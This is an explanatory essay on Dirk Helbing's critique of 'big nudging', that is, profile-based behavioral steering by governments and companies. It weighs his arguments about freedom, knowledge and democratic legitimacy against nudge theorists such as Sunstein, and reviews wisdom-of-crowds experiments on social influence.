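# Dirk Helbing's critique of "big nudging" and algorithmic behavioral manipulation

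## What big nudging means and where the idea came from

Big nudging combines nudging with big data. The nudger uses a profile of each person to decide what that person sees, which shifts the person's choices without forbidding any of them. The term comes from Dirk Helbing, professor of computational social science at ETH Zurich, who opposes the practice. He argues that governments and companies can learn enough about individuals to guide what they buy, how they live and how they vote, while those individuals believe they are deciding for themselves.

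Helbing came to the subject from physics. The World Academy of Art and Science's *Curriculum Vitae* of Helbing lists degrees for work on pedestrian dynamics, collective social behavior and traffic modeling, and he later coordinated FuturICT, a European project that aimed to understand society using big data. In an early essay, *Google as God?*, Helbing (2013) drew on traffic to argue that nobody should expect supercomputers to optimize a society. They cannot optimize even the traffic lights of a big city in real time, he wrote, because the computing effort grows explosively with the size and complexity of the system.

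### Nudges before big data

The word "nudge" in this sense comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* appeared in 2008. They point out that choices are always presented in some arrangement, such as the order of a list, the boxes already ticked on a form, or the placement of food in a cafeteria. They call this arrangement the choice architecture. A nudge is any feature of it, such as fruit placed at eye level, that predictably shifts behavior without forbidding an option or much changing what the options cost.

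A workplace pension plan is the usual example of a nudge. An employer can ask new staff to sign up, or it can enroll them automatically and let them opt out. Staff have the same options either way, and opting out takes a few minutes, yet more people save under automatic enrollment because many never change the default. Thaler and Sunstein call the policy behind such defaults libertarian paternalism. It is paternalist because an institution steers people toward what would benefit them by their own judgment, and libertarian because they stay free to choose otherwise.

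The employer in this example doesn't need to know anything about individual employees. A 25-year-old with debts and a 60-year-old with savings get the same default, which may suit one of them badly. Supporters of nudging have proposed adding the missing knowledge. Deloitte's *The last-mile problem* argues that behavioral nudges belong in the ordinary toolkit of predictive analytics, using the 2012 US presidential campaign as an illustration. Helbing has the same combination of nudging and predictive analytics in mind but draws the opposite conclusion.

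### From the magic wand to the Digital Manifesto

Helbing's favorite image for the new power is a magic wand, and its meaning changed during 2014. In May he published an article in the Swiss magazine *Die Volkswirtschaft* whose German title translates as "Big Data: magic wand and raw material of the 21st century". Here the wand was big data itself, and Helbing thought it mostly a good thing to have. In his own English version, *BIG DATA* (Helbing, 2014), he wrote about smarter energy use, personalized medicine and Switzerland's chance to lead Europe in the field. He named cybercrime, unreliable correlations, discrimination and the loss of privacy as risks, but not manipulation.

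By October the wand had become a tool for manipulating people. In a blog chapter that month, Helbing imagined a "wise king" with a Crystal Ball, which predicts the course of society from data about everyone, and a Magic Wand, which gets people to make the choices the king prefers. People react to forecasts about themselves, and their reaction can make the forecast false, so a king who wanted reliable forecasts would have to hide them and guide behavior secretly. Helbing described this scheme in order to reject it. He cited Facebook's experiment on its users' moods as a sign that the wand was not pure fantasy, although he put the number of users at 600 million when it was about 690,000, and the changes the researchers measured were very small.

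The term "big nudging" appeared in the same month. The earliest use listed in the *big nudging* entry of Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, is from an article by Helbing dated 1 October 2014. He wrote that big IT companies and "smart nations" were trying to steer societies through big nudging.

A longer paper from April 2015, *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* (Helbing, 2015), does not contain the term but sets out most of the critique. It was published in the Swiss law journal *Jusletter IT* on 21 May 2015. Helbing calls both personalized advertising and nudging "manipulative technologies" and ranks them as probably the most dangerous of the digital technologies he discusses, since people may not notice them at work. In the footnotes he distinguishes two kinds of unfree society: "Big Brother", a dictatorship that rests on surveillance,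 and "Big Manipulator", which he calls a manipulatorship. Unlike surveillance, which restrains people who know or suspect they are being watched, manipulation works best on people who suspect nothing, so Helbing wanted nudges to be labeled, as advertisements are. He also proposed a warning, like those about a medicine's side effects, to tell users that a product was manipulating their decisions to make them live more healthily. They could then refuse it at no charge.

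The Digital Manifesto made the term known. Helbing wrote it with the economist Bruno Frey, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the molecular biologist Ernst Hafen, the historian of science Michael Hagner, the lawyer and AI entrepreneur Yvonne Hofstetter, the ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven, the database researcher Roberto Zicari and the international relations scholar Andrej Zwitter. It appeared in German in 2015 in the popular science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, under a title that means "Digital democracy instead of data dictatorship". The English version came out in its sister magazine, *Scientific American*, on 25 February 2017, according to the publication note in a later reprint by Helbing, Frey and colleagues (2017). Between the two versions, a Swiss magazine article of December 2016 brought Cambridge Analytica to wide attention, and the English reading list includes that article.

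Scientific American's *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?* has nine authors, and all of them can easily be credited with things that only one wrote. All nine wrote the long main text and the strategy section after it, and they also published the strategy section separately in German. A box on China is unsigned in English, but the German reprint includes it in the joint chapter. The other boxes are signed. Every author except Hagner signed one, and Zicari and Zwitter signed theirs together.

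In a box published under his name alone, "Big Nudging – Ill-Designed for Problem Solving", Helbing claims that nudging tricks people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. He also draws a comparison with B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who conditioned animals with rewards and punishments. All nine authors signed the joint text, which also criticizes top-down control of this sort, calling a society under it "nothing else than a totalitarian regime with a rosy cover".

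### How the steering is supposed to work

Helbing described every part of the mechanism, either alone or with his eight co-authors, but they never wrote it down as a procedure. The parts fit together in five steps.

1. Somebody collects data. Browsers, phones, bank cards and household devices leave traces of what people search for, buy, read and visit. Helbing estimated in April 2015 that companies held 3,000 to 5,000 records on more or less every person in the industrialized world. The research institute bidt adds that people who never signed up for a service end up in its data too, for instance when a friend lets an app read an address book.

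2. Software turns the records into a profile. It infers things the person never stated, such as interests, moods and the party the person is likely to vote for.

3. From the profile the software predicts how the person will respond to a given message, offer or ranking of search results.

4. The operator tailors the suggestion accordingly. Nobody can read everything, so everybody depends on filters, and Helbing (2017), in *From remote-controlled to self-controlled citizens*, observes that whoever builds the filters determines what people see.

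5. The operator repeats the suggestion, with adjustments, until the choice feels like the person's own. Helbing and his colleague Evangelos Pournaras took this to be happening already: in a press release, ETH Zürich's *The battle for informational self-determination* (2015), they argue that algorithms determine many choices which people regard as theirs.

Big nudging depends on predicting what people will do, and Helbing's evidence that this is possible is weak. His blog chapter reported that studies of phone and GPS data could forecast more than 90 percent of people's movements, because daily life is repetitive. The April 2015 paper gives the 90 percent figure for predictions of individual behavior in general, but cites no study. A model that can predict that a woman will be at her desk on Tuesday morning may still be unable to predict which sentence would persuade her to walk home.

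The manifesto's "resonance effect" belongs to the last step. Helbing and his eight co-authors argue that for manipulation to go unnoticed, the suggestions must suit the individual. The English text uses "customized". The German text, reprinted by Helbing, Frey and colleagues (2017) in *Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur*, uses "kompatibel", which is closer to the idea that a suggestion gets through when it agrees well enough with what the person already thinks. Repetition then strengthens the existing leaning. In the end people hear mostly their own opinions, which is known as the echo chamber or, in the writer Eli Pariser's phrase, the filter bubble. Helbing and colleagues conclude that groups in separate bubbles stop understanding each other, so that society polarizes even if nobody intended it. They also conclude that anyone who wants to change the opinion of a whole society can do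 so only slowly, with delayed effects that are hard to reverse.

This is somewhat at odds with another of their charges, that big nudging brings the actions of many people into line. (The German word is *Gleichschaltung*, the Nazi term for forcing institutions into conformity.) If suggestions must agree with what each person already believes, they should drive people apart at least as readily as they make them alike. Perhaps the critics mean that people become more alike within each group while the groups drift apart, but they do not say so.

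Suppose a health ministry wants people to walk more. Without individual profiles, it can send everyone the same letter, saying that walking half an hour a day lowers the risk of heart disease. Some people take the advice, most throw the letter away, and the ministry never learns who did which.

If the ministry also has profiles of people, it can tailor its messages to each of them. One woman drives to work, has searched for back pain remedies and looks at her phone at half past seven. At that time, she gets a message saying that walking eases a stiff back, with a map of a pleasant route to her office. A man who posts his running times online gets a ranking of his street that puts him fourth. A widower who answers every message from his grandchildren gets a picture of a grandfather pushing a stroller. None of these messages mentions heart disease. The ministry tracks who walks, drops the messages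 that failed and sends new variants of those that worked.

All three can easily ignore what they receive without penalty, so the messages are still nudges by Thaler and Sunstein's definition. But everybody who got the letter read the same claim, and a doctor who disagreed could write to a newspaper about it. The tailored messages give each person a different reason, and no recipient knows what the others got. The same profiles could also be used to sell running shoes or win votes for the minister.

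In a 2017 article, the legal scholar Karen Yeung called a closely related idea the "hypernudge." She emphasized the feedback loop, in which algorithms keep rearranging each person's choice architecture in response to what that person has just done. She analyzes it as a form of regulation through design, while Helbing's case relies more on his beliefs about complex systems and collective intelligence.

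### Citizen scores, states and companies

*Eine Strategie für das digitale Zeitalter*, by Helbing, Frey and colleagues, names big nudging and citizen scores together as two abuses of centrally collected personal data. The two work in nearly opposite ways. A citizen score attaches open rewards and penalties to behavior. According to the box on China in Scientific American, the score determines a person's credit terms and access to certain jobs and travel visas, and the conduct of friends counts toward it. People must know about a score for it to influence them, and it works by penalizing the wrong choice, which a nudge by definition does not do. In Helbing's 2015 terms, the score belongs to Big Brother and big nudging to Big Manipulator.

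The description of China also overstated what existed at the time. The country had no single score for every citizen. Its Supreme People's Court kept a blacklist, the city of Rongcheng ran its own credit system, and Sesame Credit was a commercial rating from the Alibaba group.

Helbing does not always separate nudges from economic incentives. In his box, he counts personalized prices among the tools of big nudging and says they may punish or reward people for their clicks. But a higher price is an ordinary economic incentive, even when it is tailored to the buyer, so strictly speaking it falls outside big nudging, which covers tailored suggestions.

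Helbing consistently applies the term to both governments and companies. Libertarian paternalism, as Thaler and Sunstein define it, aims to benefit the person being nudged, but big nudging doesn't have to. Helbing's examples in the box range from buying overpriced products to voting for a political party, and in his 2017 paper he warns that a technology for encouraging healthy living could equally promote nationalism or hatred of minorities. Zwitter's definition, in a November 2015 interview that Word Spy quotes, also doesn't specify who does the nudging. He says that algorithms work out which stimuli will make a group respond in the desired way, whereas Helbing usually refers to individuals.

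The joint German text emphasizes the state's role, describing big nudging as close to the deliberate incapacitation of citizens through "staatlich geplante Verhaltenssteuerung" (state-planned behavioral control). The 2017 English version drops the reference to the state and adds the word "propaganda", so the charge can apply to a company or an election campaign as well as a ministry.

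## The argument against nudge theory

Helbing and his co-authors argue that nudging takes decisions away from the people who should make them, that nobody knows enough to steer a society well, and that voters cannot control a government that shapes what they want. They combine these arguments, but each has its own premises, so one can be wrong even if another is right.

Defenders of nudging do not seem to have answered the manifesto directly, and Thaler and Sunstein wrote their replies with other critics in mind. The nearest thing to an answer is *Nudging hell und dunkel* ("Nudging light and dark") by Lucia Reisch (2020), a consumer researcher who has published with Sunstein. She complains that the media like to mix up digital nudging with the justified debate about personalization and targeting. Dietrich Meyer-Ebrecht wrote an early commentary on the manifesto in FIfF-Kommunikation (2015),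 the magazine of a German association of socially engaged computer scientists. He shared the manifesto's worry but found the text too loosely argued and not biting enough.

### Self-determination

Helbing claims in his signed box in Scientific American that nudging works through people's psychological weaknesses. If so, a choice produced by nudging is not really the chooser's own. In the joint text, the nine authors add that the more others know about us, the less likely our choices are to be free. They admit that manipulative technologies are "only partly effective", but they think freedom is still disappearing, slowly enough that few people resist. They also cite Kant's view that a state that tries to determine its citizens' happiness is a despot.

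In his April 2015 paper, Helbing asked who should be held responsible when manipulation leads someone to make a bad decision. He thought it was probably the manipulator.

Helbing's comparison with Skinner does not support this argument, because a pension default neither rewards nor punishes anyone. Nudge theory grew instead out of work by Daniel Kahneman and others on the mental shortcuts people take and the predictable errors they cause. Skinner saw little value in such explanations. His experiments more closely resemble incentives, such as app points or the personalized prices in Helbing's box.

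Not all nudges exploit a weakness. A calorie label informs people, and a reminder about a dental appointment helps them do what they already meant to do. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Labels and reminders pass this test. A default passes to the extent that people take it as the planners' advice, but it also works because people never get around to changing it, and Sunstein admits that this is less straightforward. He answers that the same inertia would keep people out of a plan they had to sign up for. Since there has to be some default, an official who hides nothing is not manipulating anyone by choosing one.

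Thaler and Sunstein have answered the charge that nudging undermines freedom by arguing that some choice architecture is unavoidable, that opting out stays easy, and that a government should use only nudges it would be willing to defend in public. They took this last requirement, the publicity principle, from the philosopher John Rawls. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (2015), a reply to ten papers on nudging, Sunstein concludes that people keep their full agency because nudges leave them free to choose.

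The replies work well for a pension plan but much less well for hidden steering based on profiles. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and a search engine has to list some result first, but both can do so without data about the person looking. The operator chooses to collect that data and tailor the order to each person.

The widower in the walking campaign can easily ignore the picture he got of a grandfather with a stroller, but he cannot refuse to be steered unless he knows it is happening. Reisch accepts this limit. In her view, real freedom of choice rules out both invisible algorithms and prohibitive exit costs. Yvonne Hofstetter, in her own box in Scientific American, advises people to stop responding to digital stimuli, but she fears that this choice may soon disappear too.

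Publicity is the most difficult condition to meet. An employer can explain its pension default to everyone in a paragraph. A ministry with thousands of message variants could publish its method, but it might be reluctant to tell the widower that it chose the picture because he always answers his grandchildren. Sunstein offers a useful test for such cases when he writes that the distinguishing mark of manipulation is often a justified sense of betrayal afterward. An employee will rarely feel betrayed when she learns that her company enrolled her in a pension plan, but a woman who learns that a ministry used her searches for back pain remedies may well.

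*Nudging* (von Grafenstein, Hölzel and colleagues, 2018), a study funded by Germany's research ministry, proposes a public register of nudges to offset their secrecy. It also finds influence aimed at conscious decisions easier to justify than influence that uses unconscious processes. A register would not necessarily make government nudges useless, since Reisch cites tests in which disclosed nudges worked as well as undisclosed ones.

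In *Deciding by Default*, Sunstein argues that personalized default rules would reduce the problems of a single default for everyone. He mentions the cost of collecting the information and the privacy questions it raises, and he qualifies his support for such rules with "at least when choice architects can be trusted". Helbing objects that choice architects can't be trusted. Ordinary people seem wary too. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein reports reactions to "predictive shopping", in which a seller uses customers' past purchases to choose goods for them. Most people preferred to choose for themselves. This should trouble a libertarian paternalist, who wants to make people better off by their own judgment.

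Sunstein is fairly close to Helbing on hidden manipulation. He counts Facebook's experiment on its users' moods as manipulative, and in his book *Manipulation* (2025) he writes that most nudges are not manipulative but some cross the line. In another chapter he discusses a legal right not to be manipulated. He would start by prohibiting the worst practices, such as hiding terms from customers or signing people up, without being asked, for programs that take their money and time. The two still disagree about ordinary nudges: Sunstein judges them case by case, while Helbing, in his box, condemns nudging as a technique.

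### Knowledge

Helbing thinks that even a benevolent ruler would fail at big nudging, because nobody knows which goal to steer society toward or what side effects the steering will have. Optimizing a society requires a goal function, a measure of what counts as better, such as output per head, sustainability, happiness or life expectancy. Helbing and his eight co-authors argue in Scientific American that there is no way to determine the best one, and that people often find out only afterward what would have been better. They add that in a complex society an improvement in one area "almost inevitably" makes another area worse. A bad goal does the most damage when everyone pursues it, so Helbing recommends that different people pursue different goals using different sources of information, much as an investor diversifies a portfolio.

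Sunstein concedes much of this. Following John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, he argues that manipulators usually don't know the chooser's situation, tastes and values. He says that anyone who cares only about welfare should celebrate a manipulator who is benign and never makes mistakes, rather like Helbing's wise king. But he adds that real manipulators are unlikely to be either benign or all-knowing.

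Big data could supply some of the missing knowledge about individuals. Mill complained that society judges people by general presumptions, which may not fit the particular case, and a good profile might fit it better. But a record of what people did doesn't establish what they want. A smoker's bank card may show ten years of cigarette purchases without showing that she has wanted to quit for nine of those years. Nor can data about individuals settle whether a country should put happiness before life expectancy.

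The manifesto's examples are weaker than the argument they illustrate. According to the authors, everybody in Germany was encouraged to get vaccinated during the swine flu epidemic of 2009. Some vaccinated people developed narcolepsy, which causes sudden attacks of sleep, and the authors call it fortunate that more people had not followed the advice. Hanna Nohynek and colleagues estimated in 2012 that the vaccine had caused about one case of narcolepsy for every 16,000 vaccinated Finns aged 4 to 19. But whether the low uptake was fortunate also depends on how many infections and deaths a higher uptake would have prevented, which the authors don't consider.

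The vaccination campaign was also an open appeal to the public, with no profiles and no hidden steering. Someone who ignored it and studied all the evidence published by the fall of 2009 would not have known about the narcolepsy either. The case does support the more modest point that bad advice does more harm when more people follow it, so a very effective nudge would make an unknown risk worse.

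The other example is health insurers who hand out fitness bracelets to prevent heart disease. The authors say this "might result in more hip operations" but give no figures. Even if they are right, somebody would have to weigh the additional operations against the heart attacks avoided.

Helbing makes a worse inference in his own box. He writes that 90 countries already use nudging and yet global warming, terrorism, cybercrime and debt crises persist, so nudging is no cure for such problems. He gives no source for the number. More importantly, governments have mostly used nudges for smaller matters such as pensions and late tax payments. Where they tried nudges on larger problems, the results should be compared with what would have happened without them, because a problem can persist even if nudging has reduced it. Also, most of these were ordinary nudges that used no personal profiles.

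He has a stronger case when he doubts the underlying science, although his claim that 60 percent of results in psychology are not reproducible is too sweeping. The figure resembles the outcome of a 2015 project in which the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals and judged that 39 percent of the results held up. Governments can respond by running their own trials. Reisch describes the approach of Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, the first government "nudge unit", as "test, learn, and adapt". She also asks for cost-benefit analyses that include unintended effects, such as people doing the opposite out of defiance. Trials can show whether a nudge works on the people it is meant for, but they would probably miss a harm that affects one person in 16,000 or takes twenty years to appear.

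A more general difficulty is that the knowledge argument applies to almost any policy. Hargreaves Heap (2021) argues in *The "Problem" Is Different and So Is the "Solution"* that most of the warnings from two other critics of nudging, the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, hold for every kind of government intervention and have not stopped governments before. Taxes and bans have side effects, and so would the decentralized information systems that the manifesto recommends. Helbing could answer that decentralized systems make smaller and more varied mistakes, which people can notice and correct. That seems right, but then his objection is to scale and irreversibility. It counts heavily against one national system that steers everybody toward the same goal, but hardly applies to a pension default that an employer can change next year.

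### Legitimacy

Voters in a democracy can remove their government, but a government that can shape what voters want can manufacture the consent that is meant to keep it in check. Helbing and his eight co-authors suspect that governments can influence search results and recommendations. They warn in Scientific American that a government could use this influence during an election to win over undecided voters. Such manipulation would be hard to detect, and whoever controlled the technology could win "by nudging themselves to power". A government that won this way would lack the free consent that entitles it to govern, even if it were competent.

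Reisch replies that nudging as a policy must by definition serve the welfare of citizens, so state propaganda, which serves the people in power, is not regulatory nudging. The definition is reasonable, but it won't prevent a minister from reusing the profiles and messages of a health campaign in an election. Reisch would put all nudging by the state under parliamentary control, which helps against a rogue ministry but less against a majority that owes its seats to the technology. Helbing's 2015 proposal about superintelligent machines would suit this case better. He wanted the opposition and its experts to have access to them as well, because the choice of goal is a political question. Von Grafenstein and colleagues want a legal basis for any choice architecture the state is responsible for, and they consider it legitimate only if it leaves no doubt that elections are undistorted.

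Sunstein argues that some manipulation is part of campaigning because everyone knows a campaign wants votes, but that a government faces much stricter norms because the public is sovereign. This supports Helbing's case against the ministry. The argument is less convincing for campaigns that use big nudging, because voters can discount a poster they recognize as campaign material, but a search ranking does not look like campaign material.

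Hargreaves Heap reaches a stronger conclusion than Helbing, and his argument doesn't depend on nudges being secret or being used to steal elections. In his experience, politicians don't much care whether nudges are paternalistic and like them as a cheap way of getting what they want. He wants to persuade them that their job is to choose rules, such as laws and taxes, that change the options for everyone. A nudge changes what some people pick without changing their options, so he thinks it has no place in politics. The distinction is less clear than he suggests, because a law like Britain's that makes every employer enroll its staff in a pension automatically is both a general rule and a nudge. His argument is stronger against big nudging, which pushes each person differently and so leaves parliament no common rule to debate.

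The legitimacy argument and the knowledge argument appear to contradict each other. The manifesto describes attempts to control opinion as "doomed to fail" because nobody knows how best to use big nudging, but a few paragraphs later it claims that whoever controls big nudging can win elections. If big nudging is so crude, it is unclear why anyone should fear it.

Most of the contradiction disappears if changing a single choice is easier than steering a society to a good outcome. A campaign has a clear goal, a fixed date and an exact count of the results, and it doesn't need to know what is good for people. If a government is about to lose an election by 495,000 votes to 505,000, it can win by getting 5,001 people to switch sides, about one voter in 200. To make the same million people healthier or more prosperous, it would need to choose the right goal and then cope with side effects for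 decades. The authors themselves say that opinion control fails as a means of optimization. Helbing came close to this position in April 2015, when he wrote that somebody could probably run a society by surveillance, manipulation and coercion, but not well or for long.

Under this distinction, the danger to elections depends on whether tailored messages can move one voter in 200 and whether rival parties with the same tools cancel each other out. (A search engine without competitors has no such rival, which is why the manifesto warns about market dominance.) The manifesto offers little evidence on either point beyond an experiment, described in Gigerenzer's box, that showed rigged search results to undecided Indian voters. The distinction also fails to defend the manifesto's darkest picture, a society of people who respond to stimuli like "mere receivers of commands", because control that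 complete would require the mastery of social complexity that Helbing says nobody can have.

### Where the two sides agree

According to Helbing's box in Scientific American, Thaler's favorite example of a good nudge is GPS route guidance, and Helbing accepts it without reservation. The user switches the device on and off, enters the destination and chooses among several routes. Route guidance combines personal data with individual suggestions, much as big nudging does, but Helbing finds it acceptable because the user sets the goal.

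By that standard, automatic pension enrollment falls short even though everybody can leave, because the employer set the goal and the employee never asked for help. Thaler and Sunstein would reply that she wants to save but has not gotten around to it. The real disagreement is probably over whether a planner may infer people's goals and act on the inference. Thaler and Sunstein think so, as long as people can easily refuse, while Helbing wants people to state their goals first. Even the GPS user has to trust the company somewhat, because she picks the destination but it picks the routes it shows her, and it could favor streets with paying advertisers.

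Helbing doesn't reject all other nudging either. His conditions resemble those for medical treatment. Anyone who uses big nudging should have a solid scientific basis, submit to ethical review and democratic control, and demonstrate statistically significant improvements with acceptable side effects. Users should be told about these side effects, and the person treated should make the final decision. Reisch and Sunstein could accept most of these conditions. The conditions also weaken the knowledge argument, since no nudge could meet them if nobody could ever foresee its effects.

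In his April 2015 paper, Helbing also wanted to monitor manipulation attempts and limit their effect size. Medicine has no similar limit, since a strong effect is usually welcome there. He feared herding, in which many people move the same way at once, as in a stock market bubble. He also thought that open manipulation on a large scale might be almost as bad as hidden manipulation, so labeling it would not be enough for him.

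In a box in Scientific American, Helbing's co-author Gerd Gigerenzer rejects both nudging and "techno-paternalism", which replaces human judgment with algorithms. He wants schools and parents to teach risk literacy, an informed way of dealing with health, money and technology. To those who say that people lack the intelligence or discipline for it, he replies that people once said the same about reading and writing. His example is a doctoral student who kept interrupting his dissertation to read e-mail, until he learned to open his account only in the morning, at noon and in the evening. The student changed his own choice architecture, which Reisch would call a self-nudge, so nudging and risk literacy are closer than Gigerenzer makes them sound.

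Gigerenzer's work also poses a problem for Helbing. In "On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism", a 2015 article on the manifesto's reading list, Gigerenzer argues that supporters of nudging exaggerate how irrational and unteachable people are. If he is right, people need nudges less, but manipulators also have fewer fixed weaknesses to exploit, and Helbing's argument about self-determination relies on those weaknesses. Education is also a limited defense against big nudging, because a well-taught citizen can judge the messages she receives but can't see the ones other people received.

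Bruno Frey doesn't condemn all nudging. In 2015 he and the economist Jana Gallus published a chapter entitled "Beneficial and Exploitative Nudges", a distinction that depends on whom a nudge serves, not on the psychology behind it. In his box in the manifesto, Frey proposes giving regions and communes more power over taxes and spending, and letting citizens decide particular issues by referendum after a structured debate. Every official body would have a devil's advocate to develop counterarguments and alternatives to each proposal. He would pick at random among the options that survive the debate, so that unconventional ideas get a chance. Dispersed power would make it harder for one government to steer everybody, and a lottery among the final options would leave a manipulator less to gain. Referendums are a more doubtful protection, because anyone who can nudge undecided voters in an election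 can nudge them in a referendum too.

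## What experiments show about crowds, nudges and participation

Laboratory experiments can at least partly test Helbing's argument that steering people makes them worse at solving problems together. In Schweizer Monat's *You are the target!*, he writes that a crowd is wise only if nobody manipulates its search for information and solutions, because only then do people come up with many different answers. He argues that combining those answers typically gives better ones and can often beat the experts, but that a "madness of crowds" can result if manipulation narrows the range.

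### The 2011 experiment

Helbing helped design the best-known experiment on this question. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students at ETH Zurich to estimate six numbers, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy or the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, in groups of twelve, and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw no other answers on two of the questions, the group's average on another two, and everyone's estimates on the remaining two. An answer within 10 percent of the truth earned 1.40 francs and one more than 40 percent off earned nothing, so students had no financial reason to agree with each other.

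The crowd's average guess was accurate only if it was calculated in the right way. A few students guessed far too high, so the ordinary mean of the first guesses about the number of murders was 838, while the true number was 198. The geometric mean, which gives extreme guesses less weight, was 174. Lorenz and colleagues therefore did most of their analysis on the logarithms of the guesses.

When students saw other people's estimates, their own became much less diverse, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The students nonetheless became more confident. The truth also lay closer to the edge of the group's range of estimates. The researchers scored its position from 6, when half of the twelve estimates lay on each side of the truth, to 0, when the truth lay outside the range. The score was about one point lower with social information than without it.

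According to a footnote in the paper, the collective error declined slightly under social influence, especially when students saw the average. A few huge guesses had inflated that average, so it pulled the typical estimate, which was too low, closer to the truth. The crowd's guesses became less diverse and its members became more confident without good reason, but its best estimate did not get worse.

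### Why less diversity can mean better individuals and a worse crowd

The argument about diversity rests on an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

(truth − group average)² = average of (truth − estimate)² − average of (estimate − group average)²

The collective error, which is the squared error of the group's average guess, equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their diversity. Diversity is the average squared distance of the guesses from the group's average. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 60, 90 and 150. Their errors are 40, 10 and 50, and the squares of these, 1,600, 100 and 2,500, average 1,400. The group's average guess is 100, so the diversity is also 1,400 and the collective error is zero.

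| Estimates | Group average | Average individual error | Diversity | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 90, 150 | 100 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0 |
| 95, 110, 125 | 110 | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| 65, 110, 155 | 110 | 1,450 | 1,350 | 100 |
| 80, 110, 170 | 120 | 1,800 | 1,400 | 400 |

If the same three people talk and then guess 95, 110 and 125, two of them have improved and the third is no further off than before, but the crowd has gotten worse because the errors no longer cancel out. This is the danger Helbing has in mind. However, the identity does not make diversity valuable in itself. Guesses of 65, 110 and 155 are far more diverse, yet the collective error is still 100, because the average individual error has risen by as much as the diversity.

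The psychologist Simon Farrell pointed out in 2011 that social information had improved the Zurich students' individual estimates. This follows from the identity: if diversity falls and the collective error stays the same, individual error must fall too. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues, including Helbing, accepted this in *Reply to Farrell* (2011). They were worried that an outsider who consults the group would hear a range of confident opinions and conclude that the truth lies in the middle, when it may be near the edge. They called this "collective tunnel vision". It is a reasonable warning to anyone who relies on committees, but it is narrower than the claim that influence makes crowds stupid.

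### When influence helps

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, asked students at the University of Pennsylvania 16 estimation questions. Some of the students then discussed each question online for 90 seconds, in groups of 8 to 10, before answering again. Discussion significantly improved the estimates on 12 of the 16 questions, while students who worked alone did not improve on any. Confidence did not rise systematically.

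Gürçay and colleagues then reanalyzed the Zurich data, measuring error as the plain distance from the truth, and found that social influence had helped there too. When they applied the Zurich team's logarithmic measure to their own data, they reached much the same conclusions as that team had. The results of the two experiments are therefore consistent, and the dispute is largely about how to measure accuracy. But in their main tests, Gürçay and colleagues compared the errors of individuals, and Helbing and his co-authors had already conceded that individuals improve.

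*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Joshua Becker's 2018 dissertation, describes an experiment on the group's average itself that he, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online and placed most of them in networks of 40, where each person saw the average of their neighbors' estimates and could revise their own twice. In networks where everybody had the same number of neighbors, the diversity of estimates fell by 43 percent, as Lorenz and colleagues would have predicted. But the average individual's error fell by 23 percent, and the error of the group's mean by 10 percent. People whose first guesses were good revised them less, so they had more weight in the final result.

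In other networks, one person had far more connections than anyone else. The group's estimate improved when this person's guess was on the same side of it as the truth, and got worse otherwise. This supports Helbing better than his own experiment does, because a dominant search engine holds much the same position in a society. The lesson would be to worry about concentrated influence rather than all influence. However, the central person in the experiment was an ordinary participant who was paid for being right, unlike a manipulator.

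The effect of social influence also depends on where the crowd's guesses start. Frank Schweitzer, a co-author of the 2011 experiment, and two colleagues studied this with a computer model in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer, 2012). In their model, social influence draws each estimate toward the group's average, while personal conviction draws it back toward the person's first guess. When most guesses are low and a few are very high, the average lies above the typical guess, so influence pushes the typical guess upward. That helps a crowd that started too low, at least until it overshoots, and harms one that started too high. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether social influence is good or bad for crowds in general. In the Zurich experiment, the typical guess started too low on all six questions, which fits the small improvement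 in the footnote.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that even concentrated influence sometimes improves a group's estimate. A few extreme guesses can badly skew a simple average. A person picked at random has probably made a more ordinary guess, so giving that person extra weight can bring the group's estimate closer to the truth. Equal influence worked better when the first guesses included few extreme values. However, the model behind this result places people at the center of the network at random, whereas a propagandist would choose who goes there.

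### From other people's guesses to hidden steering

None of these experiments involved manipulation. Participants saw honest information about what others thought and had every reason to look for the right answer. In big nudging, an operator with its own goal would send each person a different suggestion and hide the purpose. Nobody can infer the effects of big nudging from these experiments, and Helbing doesn't explain how he extends their results to it.

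The identity suggests that he may be wrong to look for the damage in a loss of diversity. Suppose an operator persuades the people who guessed 60, 90 and 150 to add 20 each, making their guesses 80, 110 and 170. Their diversity is still 1,400, but the average has moved to 120 and the collective error has risen from 0 to 400. A crowd can be badly misled without becoming less diverse, so anyone who watched only for converging opinions would miss it. But if rival operators pushed people in opposite directions, the shifts might cancel out.

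Averages are also a poor model for much of what Helbing means by collective intelligence. An election result can't be checked against a true value, and Lorenz and colleagues chose factual questions because they needed one. Averaging also doesn't help when a group has to invent something. Becker notes that two wrong guesses can combine into a good one, but two mediocre solutions don't reliably do so. On problem solving, Helbing's view is better supported by a 2007 computer model by David Lazer and Allan Friedman, in which groups that shared their ideas too efficiently settled on an inferior solution. A similar experiment with tailored, hidden suggestions would test his claim much more directly.

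### How far nudges move people

An operator can mislead a crowd only if its suggestions have some effect. Stefanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is moderate by the usual conventions. Such an average is too high if studies that found an effect are more likely to be published while others go unpublished. According to the World Economic Forum's *What is nudge theory and does it work?* (2022), Mertens and colleagues judged this publication bias too mild to change the result much.

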